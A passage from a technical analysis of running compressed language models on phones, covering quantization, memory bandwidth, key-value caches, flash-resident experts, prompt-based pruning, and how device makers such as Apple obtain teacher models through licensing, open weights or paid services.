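| On-device | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

Compression cut the phone model's memory use to an eighth and lowered its score on each test by about three points. That is a good trade, since a 16-bit model using the same memory would have fewer than 400 million parameters. Apple's benchmark table puts its phone model ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B on MMLU, 67.9 to 66.4, but it uses the score from before compression. The version on the phone scores lower than the uncompressed Qwen model. The two tests also don't measure whether the model still copies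 names and dates correctly, or whether it refuses the same requests as before.

The server model benefits from Apple's control of its own chips. Apple compresses the weights in a format designed for the surface images in video games, which its graphics processors can unpack with dedicated circuits and almost no overhead. Each block of 36 weights takes 128 bits, or 3.56 bits per weight. Apple also stores a separate 16-bit number for each block, which would bring the total to 4 bits per weight.

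### One bit per weight

PrismML, a startup founded by researchers from Caltech, compresses models much further. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* presents two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model that takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. One version limits each weight to −1 or +1, and the other also allows 0. Each group of 128 weights shares a scale, which adds 0.125 bits per weight, so the two-value version needs 1.125 bits per weight and the three-value version needs log₂ 3 + 0.125 = 1.71. PrismML reports sizes of 3.9 GB and 5.9 GB. Only the smaller model is meant for phones, because an iPhone with 12 GB of memory gives an app about 6 GB for the model and its working data.

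The 5.9 GB figure assumes the weights are packed as tightly as possible. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the download page for the three-value version, lists a file format that uses 2 bits per weight. In that format, 27 billion weights and their scales would take about 7.2 GB.

These are PrismML's own scores, measured with the models reasoning at length before answering:

| Ability | Original | Three values | Two values |
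|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using software tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

PrismML says the model keeps 90% of the original's performance at 1 bit, and that tool use "stays within a few points of full precision". But its own table shows the phone version's tool-use score falling 14 points, from 80 to 66 out of 100. Tool use and following instructions are among the abilities that declined most, and they matter more to a phone assistant than contest maths.

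*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026), a paper by researchers at Apple and Texas A&M, compares the two-value model with the 16-bit original on four programming benchmarks. The two-value model's first-attempt accuracy was 2.2 to 8.3 points lower, which fits PrismML's figure of 6.8 for coding. But when it had 50 attempts at each problem, the share it solved at least once was within 1.5 points of the original's, so compression had made the model less reliable without leaving it unable to solve many more problems. It needed two attempts to match the original's first-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks, and four attempts on the fourth.

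This remedy requires a way to recognise the right attempt. Galanti and colleagues ran each program against tests supplied with the problem, but no such test exists for a summary or a reply to a message. Extra attempts also take time. With four attempts, the 1-bit model was slower than its parent on Apple's M3 Max laptop chip but about 1.6 times as fast on the newer M5 Pro.

The evidence on other very low-bit models is more limited. *BitMTP* (2026) reports scores for two smaller three-value Bonsai models after further training. The 4-billion-parameter model, which would take up about 0.8 GB, scored 79.1 on GSM8K, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.7. Without the same models' 16-bit scores, these results can't show how much compression lowered accuracy. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) compresses finished models to exactly 1 bit per weight and reports that they match or beat models compressed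 by several other methods that use more bits. Matching other compressed models doesn't mean that they perform nearly as well as the originals.

A device maker would also want to know how a 1-bit model compares with a model that has fewer parameters but takes the same memory. At 4 bits per parameter, 3.9 GB would hold about 7.8 billion parameters, with far less rounding error in each weight. PrismML's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

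Hall (2026) reported in *PrismML releases Bonsai 27B, claiming first major AI model of its size* that PrismML's chief executive told CNBC Apple was looking at the technology. Constantin (2026), in *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone*, described the talks as early and said Apple hadn't commented. Samsung and Google have both backed PrismML. Since Bonsai 27B began as Alibaba's open-weight model, any of these companies could use the same approach without training a large model of its own.

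## Running the model in a phone's memory, and what it can do there

Even a heavily compressed model has to share the phone's working memory with the operating system and open apps. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory and the Galaxy S24 Ultra has 12 GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from August, reports that flagship phones support models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, which take up about 2 GB.

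Device makers save memory by running the model as a system service, so every app sends its prompts to the same copy. *ELMS* (Yin, Yi and colleagues, 2024) gives Google's AICore on Android as an example. An app that brought its own model would need additional space for it. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* concludes that this is impractical for most apps, so developers have a strong reason to use the phone's built-in model.

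### Why memory limits writing speed

A phone first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, and the chip's arithmetic sets the pace. It then writes the reply one token at a time, fetching all the active weights again for each one, so the writing speed has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights,

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

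Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on a Mac with an M2 Pro chip, which has a memory bandwidth of 200 GB per second. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 8 GB, which limits it to 25 tokens per second, and they measured 21.0. At 4 bits, the weights and their scales take up about 2.3 GB, which raises the limit to 87, and they measured 56.7. The model became 3.5 times smaller but only 2.7 times faster because some of the work, such as looking back at the earlier conversation, doesn't shrink with the weights.

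A flagship phone's memory delivers perhaps 60 to 80 GB per second, so the same 4-bit model couldn't generate more than about 26 to 35 tokens per second. Only the weights used for a token have to be read from memory to generate it, which is why mixtures of experts appeal to phone makers. A model with 30 billion parameters could generate text as fast as one with 2 billion if it used only 2 billion per token and all 30 billion were in working memory.

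Speculative decoding can get around the ceiling. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together, so it fetches its weights once for several tokens. But Yemets and colleagues tried six versions of this on two Apple chips, and all of them made Qwen3-4B slower overall because making and checking the guesses took more time than the correct ones saved. Apple still uses the technique. Simon, who examined Apple's 20-billion-parameter model from outside, found a draft model of only about 9 MiB and a catalogue listing draft models for 135 uses. A tiny draft model made for one feature may speed up generation even if a general one doesn't.

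Long prompts cause a different delay. Yin and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter model on a Xiaomi phone and found that the wait for the first token grows with the length of the prompt and the size of the model. The time for each later token depends mainly on the model's size. A phone that processes 600 prompt tokens per second would take five seconds to process a 3,000-token email thread before it could start writing the summary.

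### Heat and battery

Phones have no fans, so they slow down when they get hot. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had two phones write the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second break between runs. Both phones ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits per weight.

| | iPhone 16 Pro | Galaxy S24 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed (tokens per second) | 40.5 | 12.2 |
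| Speed after warming up | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| Tokens in each essay | 819 | 646 |
| Battery used by 20 essays | 5% | 7% |

The iPhone's speed fell by about 40%, mostly within the first few essays. The Samsung phone slowed less, but the researchers had switched off its screen and chosen settings that kept it cooler. They tested only one phone of each type, with different software, so the results don't establish which phone is better. The results suggest that heat is a bigger problem than battery life. At the rate the iPhone used its battery in the test, a full charge would last for about 400 essays, far more than most people would request in a day. But an assistant that worked continuously would spend nearly all its time at the lower speed.

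*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that slowing a phone down can increase the total energy it uses, because the phone takes longer to finish a task. The paper suggests switching to a smaller model or shortening replies when the phone reaches a certain temperature.

Speed also depends on which processor runs the model. Apple's chips have both a graphics processor and a Neural Engine, a section designed for AI calculations. According to Wccftech, the iPhone 17 Pro's graphics processor slows down fairly quickly under a sustained load, while the Neural Engine starts out generating text more slowly but loses less speed.

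An efficient processor isn't enough on its own, though. Hoxton Macs, a computer reseller, cites measurements by the developer Daisuke Majima on an M4 Max laptop chip. Apple's own model used 0.11 joules per token on the Neural Engine, and models on the graphics processor used 0.24 to 0.25. A model converted to run on the Neural Engine used 0.48. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but a fourfold difference on the same part of the chip is still a good argument for designing a small model around the hardware. A device maker can do that whether it trains the teacher model or licenses it.

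### The key-value cache

To write a token, a model looks back at the earlier ones. In each attention layer, every earlier token has a key, which helps determine how relevant it is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. The phone stores these instead of recalculating them for every new token. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the conversation:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

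The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value, and "heads" means the number of separate sets of keys and values in a layer. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, with 8 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 147,456 bytes to the cache. Yemets and colleagues calculate a cache of 144 MiB for 1,024 tokens and 4,608 MiB for 32,768 tokens. The larger cache is about twice the size of the model's 4-bit weights. The phone also has to read the cache for each new token, so it generates text more slowly as a conversation gets longer.

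Google's Gemma 3 4B needs much less memory because only 5 of its 34 layers use the whole text, while the others keep just the last 1,024 tokens. The model's cache grows from 136 MiB to 756 MiB over the same range.

Apple (2025) reduced the cache in its 3-billion-parameter phone model by sharing it between layers. It divided the model into two blocks, with three-eighths of the layers in the second. Those layers all reuse the keys and values from the last layer of the first block, so they need no cache of their own. This cuts the cache's memory use by 37.5%. The reply also starts sooner, because the phone can skip the second block for every prompt token except the last.

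Apple also stores the cache at 8 bits per number. Together, sharing the cache and storing it at 8 bits reduce it to about 31% (0.625 × 0.5) of the size of an unshared 16-bit cache. A cache as large as Qwen's would shrink from 4,608 MiB to 1,440 MiB.

A phone can also keep the cache between messages, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time. When Yemets and colleagues tested this on a Mac, it cut the time for the ninth turn of a conversation by 57%. But the cache then takes up memory while the user is doing something else.

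### Keeping 20 billion parameters in flash storage

Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, far more than the survey's limit for phones. Simon found them in a 4.95 GB file, which is about 2 bits per parameter. Loading the whole file would use most of the memory an iPhone allows one app. Apple instead keeps the model in flash storage, where the phone also stores photos and apps, and copies only the parts needed into working memory.

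Flash is much slower than working memory, so loading weights from it as needed doesn't work well with an ordinary mixture of experts, which can choose different experts for every token. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) tried this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses 8 per layer, so one token can require 320 experts, or 540 MiB of weights. The software used less than 3 GiB of memory in the tests that measured memory use, but the phone generated only about 2 tokens per second. A 512-token answer took around five minutes and required about 319 GB of expert weights.

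Keeping recently used experts in memory helps less than one might expect, because the phone loads experts for the other 39 layers before it returns to the same layer for the next token. Shams replayed the expert choices from five test prompts with 512 MiB set aside for experts. When the software always discarded the least recently used expert, it never found an expert it needed already in memory. When it discarded experts at random, it found them there 19% of the time. With 576 MiB, the first method found them 39% of the time, because experts then stayed just long enough to be used again.

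Apple avoids most of this loading by choosing experts for the prompt instead of for each token. According to Apple, a small part of the model processes the prompt and selects a set of experts for the phone to load. The model repeats this selection periodically as it generates text, about every 32 tokens by Simon's measurement. Shared experts, which are always active, hold a large share of the weights, so the phone has less to replace when the selection changes.

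If the replaceable experts take up 300 MB and the storage delivers 1 GB per second, about the rate in Shams's test, replacing them all takes 0.3 seconds. Doing this for every token would limit the phone to about 3 tokens per second, but doing it every 32 tokens would add less than 0.01 seconds per token. The drawback is that the model has to use the same experts for a whole stretch of text, even if a different set would suit some of the words better.

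Apple also sets the number of active parameters in advance for each use. Its speech features run with 1 billion, and harder tasks can use up to 4 billion.

In June, Apple's *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware* listed the devices that would get the model: the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, the Vision Pro with an M5 chip, and any iPad with an M4 or later or Mac with an M3 or later that has at least 12 GB of memory. Other devices that support Apple's AI features get the 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core. The phones on the list also have 12 GB, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. According to the August survey, no mixture of experts is yet practical on an 8 GB phone, and Apple's model doesn't change that.

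### The research behind Apple's design

Apple based the model on a method developed largely at the company and described in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary pruning removes the same neurons for every user and task. This method instead uses a separate 302-million-parameter model to read the prompt and score the neurons in the larger model's feed-forward blocks. The 9-billion-parameter version keeps the 6,656 highest-scoring neurons out of 24,576 in each layer, leaving a 3-billion-parameter model that stays the same for the whole reply.

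The researchers trained the two models together. They divided ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the neurons for predicting the next one. They then fine-tuned both models on several million example answers. Without the first stage, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 50.9 instead of 61.3 on school-level maths. A company can therefore start from an existing model, but it needs the weights and a good deal of further training.

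The table compares the result with three conventional models. The pruned and distilled model learned from a 12-billion-parameter teacher.

| Test | Ordinary 3B | Pruned and distilled 3B | 9B reduced to 3B for each prompt | Full 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Planning the use of tools | 25.2 | 17.5 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| MATH | 31.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
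| MMLU | 61.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.8 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 81.7 |

The new method beat distillation on four of these five tests with the same number of active parameters. A device maker can therefore improve quality by storing more weights, and this may help more than using a better teacher. It can also combine the two approaches. But the gains from extra weights shrink quickly. Starting from 12 billion parameters instead of 9 billion raised the MMLU score by only 0.6 points and lowered the tool-planning score to 37.5. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model may therefore not be much better than a smaller one of the same design.

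Choosing and loading the neurons took about 0.1 seconds on a workstation graphics card. Hou and colleagues found that their model wrote four 100-token answers in 5.6 seconds, while an ordinary mixture of experts with 2.7 billion active parameters took 28.4 seconds. They attribute the slower time to the number of expert weights the card had to read.

Switching between versions of a model can be slow on a phone. Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that enlarging a pruned 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 30% of its weights took 8.2 seconds, because the phone had to rearrange the weights in memory. They solved this by sorting the neurons by importance beforehand, so that each smaller version was one continuous block. Grouping neurons into experts, as Apple does, should also help, because the phone can copy each expert as a block.

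### What Simon measured

In October, Simon tested AFM 3 Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he didn't open the model's files. He measured memory use and power draw from outside, and ran open models on the same machine for comparison.

Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model was using 2.0 GiB of memory, including 0.7 GiB for separate safety models. An open model of the same class was using about 15 GiB. Keeping part of Apple's model in flash storage explains only some of the difference. Even with its entire 4.95 GB file in working memory, Apple's model would have needed much less than the open one, presumably because it stores fewer bits per weight.

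Apple's model also used about a third of the energy of the best open build on the same 20 maths problems. The Neural Engine drew about 4 watts, and the graphics processor stayed idle. But Apple's model scored lowest of the four, so its energy advantage would be smaller per correct answer. With only 20 problems, each one changes the score by five percentage points, so a small gap between models could easily be chance.

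These results come from a laptop, which has faster memory and better cooling than a phone. They support Apple's claim that a large model can run in little memory, but they don't show how fast the model would run on an iPhone or how hot the phone would get.

### How good the on-device models are

Simon reports that Apple's developer guide advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. Apple recommends using it to summarise, classify and refine text, pick out names and other details, and write creatively. Simon's maths problems therefore tested the model on something Apple says it isn't meant for. Apple also said its 2025 model was not designed as a chatbot for general knowledge.

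| Model | Parameters used per token | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple's graders preferred it on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 1–4 billion of 20 billion | Last of four on 20 maths problems; Apple's graders preferred its dictation to the old system's, 44.7% to 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | Competitive with Apple's 2025 model in Apple's English ratings |
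| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Competitive with Apple's 2025 model in Apple's English ratings; 73.8% on a maths contest when reasoning at length |
| Gemini Nano, next version | About 2 or 4 billion, based on Gemma 4 | No comparison with Apple's models |
| Phi Silica (Microsoft) | 3.3 billion at its 2024 launch | No comparison with Apple's models |

This evidence isn't enough to rank the current models. Apple's ratings compare AFM 3 Core with an older Apple model, and neither model won on about 31% of the prompts. For AFM 3 Core Advanced, Apple gives ratings only for speech, so outsiders don't know whether it writes better text than the 3-billion-parameter model on cheaper iPhones. Shams also notes that no matched study has shown that a large model run from flash beats a smaller one held entirely in memory.

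The companies' phone and laptop models use between 1 and 4 billion parameters for each token, whether or not the company trained its own teacher. Memory and bandwidth seem to determine that number more than the training method does.

The same limits explain why a phone gets little benefit from the reasoning that lets Qwen3-4B do well in maths contests. A 10,000-token solution would take about seven minutes at the speed of the warm iPhone in Tummalapalli's test, and that phone was running a model less than half the size of Qwen3-4B. The cache would take up another 1.5 GB of memory.

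A company doesn't have to make the phone to run a model well on it. Wccftech reports that on an iPhone 17 Pro, Google's software ran a Gemma model at 55.4 tokens per second in 641 MB of memory, while Apple's general-purpose MLX library needed 2,900 MB. Google had the advantage of knowing its own model. The result weakens the case for one company controlling the hardware, software and model, although Google still can't install its model as part of Apple's operating system.

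### How far small models are behind

Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, matched the benchmark scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks.

The delay must be longer for a phone than for an RTX 5090, because the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and an iPhone with 12 GB allows an app about 6 GB. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of any size have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That estimate and the one for the RTX 5090 use different measures, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the delay caused by size alone.

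A device maker shouldn't expect a phone model to match the newest server models, but it may not need to. A model that reliably summarises messages remains useful even after a larger one can do research. The lag behind server models matters more for an assistant that has to plan and use several apps, because users will compare it with the best assistant available.

### When a request goes to a server

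Apple's server models have improved faster than its phone models. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%, a much wider margin than for AFM 3 Core. Apple also reports about 10% higher satisfaction with text from AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, than from AFM 3 Cloud. Sending the right requests to a server is therefore important for a good assistant.

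App developers have to choose whether a request runs on the device or on a server. Apple's framework runs it on the device unless the app selects a server model. Apple's *Performance and customization of alternate options* shows that an app does this by naming the Private Cloud Compute model when it opens a session. Developers can also use outside models such as Claude or Gemini through the same framework, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. For example, an app might write short summaries on the phone and send long documents to a server for analysis.

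A fixed rule like this is predictable, so the developer can tell users in advance when their data will leave the phone. But it sends some easy documents to the server and leaves some hard messages on the phone. An app could instead try the phone's model first and use the server if the answer is poor. The user would then wait for both models whenever the first answer was poor, and the app would need a way to recognise a poor answer. That is fairly easy for a calendar entry with a missing date but difficult for a summary that sounds right and gets a name wrong.

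A small model can also judge the request before the main one starts. Yin and colleagues built one that chooses how much of the prompt to keep and how much of the main model to use, given a time limit. They trained it by trying the possible combinations on example prompts and recording which worked best. On simulated sequences of app requests, the system was on average 11 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives they tested. It chose only among options on the phone, but a device maker could train a similar model to decide when to use a server. That model would also have to account for the phone's temperature, its battery and whether it has a connection.

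## Using someone else's large model as the teacher

A device maker with no large model of its own can license a teacher, download an open-weight one or pay to query a closed one. Apple's agreement with Google is the best-known example of licensing. The two companies have said little about how the agreement works, so most accounts rely on unnamed sources.

### How Apple came to use Gemini

Apple first tried to rebuild Siri, its voice assistant, on its own models, but its server model was well behind the leading ones. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) tested the server model independently and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview outperformed it by 16.7 to 22.8%. The comparison is rough, because Gemini's score came from a public leaderboard that doesn't explain how it prompted the models.

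By mid-2025 Apple had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to train custom versions of their models that could run on Apple's servers, according to a Bloomberg report covered in 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp*. MacStories' *How Could Apple Use Open-Source AI Models?* reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, also told Siri's engineers they could use other companies' open-source models. Federighi took control of Apple's AI teams that December. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence will see sweeping changes as Craig Federighi takes control* reports that he had pushed for an outside model because he believed Apple's own couldn't compete with Google's.

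Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Google had won the contract over Anthropic, mainly on price. Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as Apple's server model, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. Gemini would plan Siri's tasks and summarise information, and Apple's models would still handle some of the other work.

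Apple reportedly saw this as temporary. Its models team was working on its own 1-trillion-parameter server model and hoped to have it ready as early as 2026. Apple hasn't given the sizes of the server models it launched that year, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them came from that project.

The companies confirmed the partnership on 12 January 2026 in a joint statement published by Google (2026). It announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", but didn't explain what "based on" meant. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* says that Apple confirmed the $1 billion fee, but the joint statement gives no price. According to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, the Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. If so, Apple has the same access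 to the model as a licensee would, under a different kind of contract.

In March, The Information published the first account of distillation, reporting from one person with direct knowledge that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models, including some for its devices. Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple, took this as a sign that the deal went much deeper than white-labelling (selling another company's product under one's own name). In October, Joux (2026) still described the arrangement as white-label Gemini in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*.

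### What Apple launched in June

Apple's written overview of its 2026 models credits a collaboration with Google but doesn't name Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* reports that Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, gave more detail at a press briefing. He said that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". The article also calls Google's contribution "distillation-based", but that term is the reporter's.

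Subramanya's wording describes distillation, and "refined" suggests that Gemini was used after the main pre-training. But he didn't name the training stage, and "outputs" could mean text or probabilities.

He was vaguer about the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, saying only that its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models. It is the most likely of the five to be an adapted Gemini, since it runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres and handles Siri's hardest requests. But Apple says that all five models started from the same foundation. Federighi said that Apple uses none of the models Google offers its customers, though that doesn't rule out one that Google made only for Apple.

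Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Bloomberg reported the same figure seven months earlier, but Apple hasn't confirmed it. That model also can't handle every Siri request, because Apple's software sends each request to one of several models, some of them on the phone.

Part of the confusion comes from the name. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, points out that Google uses "Gemini" for both its models and its assistant. Siri doesn't use that assistant or Google Search, even if all its models learned from Google's Gemini models.

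The only trace of Google that Simon could measure from outside is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. AFM 3 Core Advanced has the same vocabulary of 262,144 tokens as Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Gemma 3 uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, so the match doesn't show which family Apple worked with, or whether Apple started from Google's weights. Apple's on-device safety models have a different, smaller vocabulary, so the company didn't adopt Google's everywhere.

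### What access to a teacher is worth

A contract can give the device maker three levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

| Access | What the device maker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text | Train the student on the teacher's answers and, if the supplier provides it, on its written reasoning |
| Probabilities | Match the teacher token by token, and have the teacher score text that the student wrote |
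| Weights | Imitate the teacher's internal calculations, adapt it before distilling, prune it, and run it on private servers |

Reports differ on how Apple uses its access. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* describes Apple collecting Gemini's answers and reasoning and training smaller models on them. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* adds that, with full access, a student can also imitate the calculations that lead to an answer. A student trained only on Gemini's text couldn't do this.

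To imitate those calculations, the training software compares the numbers that a layer of the student passes on with those from a chosen layer of the teacher. It adds a second error to the usual one:

layer error = average of (*W* × *h*(student) − *h*(teacher))².

Here *h* is the list of numbers for one token. The teacher's and student's lists usually have different lengths, so the software trains a matrix, *W*, to convert one into the other, and discards it afterwards. The student gets thousands of target numbers per token from each layer it imitates, but it may be too small to reproduce how a much larger model works. Neither Apple nor Google has said whether Apple uses this method.

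The right to change the teacher may be more useful. Apple can reportedly edit Gemini so it responds the way Apple wants. If Gemini's summaries are too long for a notification, for example, Apple can fine-tune Gemini to write shorter ones and then distil the corrected model into several students. Without that right, it would have to filter Gemini's answers or fix each student separately.

Apple seems to need this because Google tuned Gemini for chatbots and coding, which, according to MacRumors, doesn't always suit Apple. A chatbot can answer in several paragraphs, while a phone often needs one line or a correctly filled-in calendar entry. Apple tells developers in its guide not to use the on-device model for code, so much of what Google's customers value in Gemini is of little use to that student. A company that trains its own teacher can choose a different balance of skills from the start.

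A very large model can also be a poor teacher in pre-training, as Mistral found, so a licensee should ask the supplier for several sizes of its model.

Matching probabilities also ties the student to the teacher's vocabulary. If a model represents each token with 2,048 numbers, a table of 262,144 tokens takes up about 537 million parameters, nearly a fifth of a 3-billion-parameter model. The 49,000-token vocabulary of Apple's 2024 phone model would need about 100 million. The larger vocabulary does cover more languages well and divide many texts into fewer tokens. A student trained on the teacher's text instead can use a different vocabulary.

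Complete access to a finished model doesn't include the data, training prompts and experiments used to develop it, unless the supplier provides them. The public doesn't know whether Apple may keep shipping and updating its student models if the agreement ends.

### Starting from open weights

An open-weight teacher gives a device maker the same technical access as the most generous contract. The device maker can calculate the model's output probabilities, inspect its layers, fine-tune it and prune it without telling anyone. The licence determines what the device maker may do with the result.

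| Licence | Examples | Terms that affect distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek-R1 | Allows commercial use and changes; DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |
| Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 | Allows commercial use and changes, and includes a patent licence |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Allows training on the model's output, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
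| Gemma Terms of Use | Google's Gemma 3 | Counts a distilled student as a derivative, so its developer must pass on Google's usage restrictions |

The naming rule in Meta's licence explains why NVIDIA called its pruned version Llama-3.1-Minitron. The licence also requires a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out. Apple has over 2.3 billion active devices, according to the figure Dubach cites, so it would have to negotiate with Meta as it would for a closed model.

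Licences also differ between versions of a model and even between sizes of the same version. Alibaba released most Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 but put the 3-billion-parameter one, the size best suited to a phone, under a research licence that excludes commercial use. Google replaced its own terms with the more permissive Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. A developer can't usually withdraw a permissive licence from weights that people have already downloaded, but it can choose stricter terms for the next model or keep that model closed.

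Several of the companies already discussed use open weights or seem to be preparing to. PrismML made its 1-bit phone model from Alibaba's Qwen, and Samsung's test software refers to Qwen and Gemma. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google optimised the phone-sized version of Gemma 4, its own open model, for the AI processor in its Pixel phones, so that apps can plan trips or control smart-home devices offline. Samsung and Xiaomi can start from the same weights, but they have to optimise them for their own chips or rely on a chip supplier to do it.

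Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which is short compared with the life of a phone. The delay also matters less for a teacher than for a server model that users talk to directly, because a small student doesn't always gain from a better teacher. For ordinary on-device features, a device maker would therefore probably lose little by choosing a good open teacher over a licensed closed one. Licensing makes more sense for an assistant like Siri, which also needs a very capable model on the server.

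### Copying a closed model through a paid service

A developer can also collect a closed model's answers through its paid service and train a student on them. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from developing competing models this way. A small model that only sorts notifications might not count as a competitor, but an assistant that can replace the supplier's app probably would.

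In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaking such terms, and in 2026 Anthropic said that other Chinese companies had used false accounts to collect large numbers of its models' answers. The evidence comes mostly from the American laboratories' own usage records, which outsiders can't easily check. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* says that Apple is paying for what Chinese companies are allegedly doing in secret.

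Apple is paying for fuller access to the model as well as permission, though. A service that returns only text rules out the on-policy distillation that worked so well for the Qwen team. Suppliers also often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which removes some of the most useful training material.

For a large device maker, the commercial risks would be worse than the technical limits. It sells an identifiable product to millions of people and often depends on the teacher's owner for search, cloud computing or apps. If a dispute forced it to stop using the student, it would have to replace the model on every device. Choosing an open-weight teacher doesn't remove this risk completely, because the teacher's developer may have trained it on a closed model's answers. The device maker wouldn't have broken a contract with the closed model's owner, but it would still want to know where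 the teacher's training data came from.

### Are large models a commodity?

The main argument for licensing is that large models are becoming interchangeable, so a device maker should buy one as it buys memory chips. In *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism*, Evans (2024) thought Apple's first AI launch reflected this view. He saw a model as most useful when it is built into a system that knows the user's context and offered as separate features that small models can run cheaply on the device, which makes the large model only one component. According to iGeeksBlog's *Apple’s AI Delay Might Be Intentional and It Could Pay Off*, some senior people at Apple reportedly agreed and expected large language models to become commonplace.

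Dubach's evidence is that rivals caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 within months and that the price of using models through paid services has fallen 97% since GPT-3. Apple's bargaining position also fits the argument. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* attributes the reported price to Apple's skill in playing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic off against each other. It also notes that Google pays Apple $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on iPhones, about 20 times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini.

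Apple designed the new Siri so that the company could replace the underlying models over time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple bets big that AI models will become commodities* (2026). Replacing a model is easier on a server than on a phone. If a new teacher had a different vocabulary, Apple would have to change the student's vocabulary or distil from text alone. Simon found that Apple's own features use small adapters on top of the main model, and those would need retraining too. He assumes that Apple already retrains them with each new operating system. If so, changing teachers at the same time would add less work.

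The falling prices are for services that answer requests, which many companies sell, so they are only limited evidence that teacher models are a commodity. Few companies with a frontier model will let a phone maker run it privately, edit it and use it to train student models. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple because it was developing its own devices. Anthropic was reportedly more expensive, so Apple's only attractive remaining supplier was Google, which makes Android and Pixel phones.

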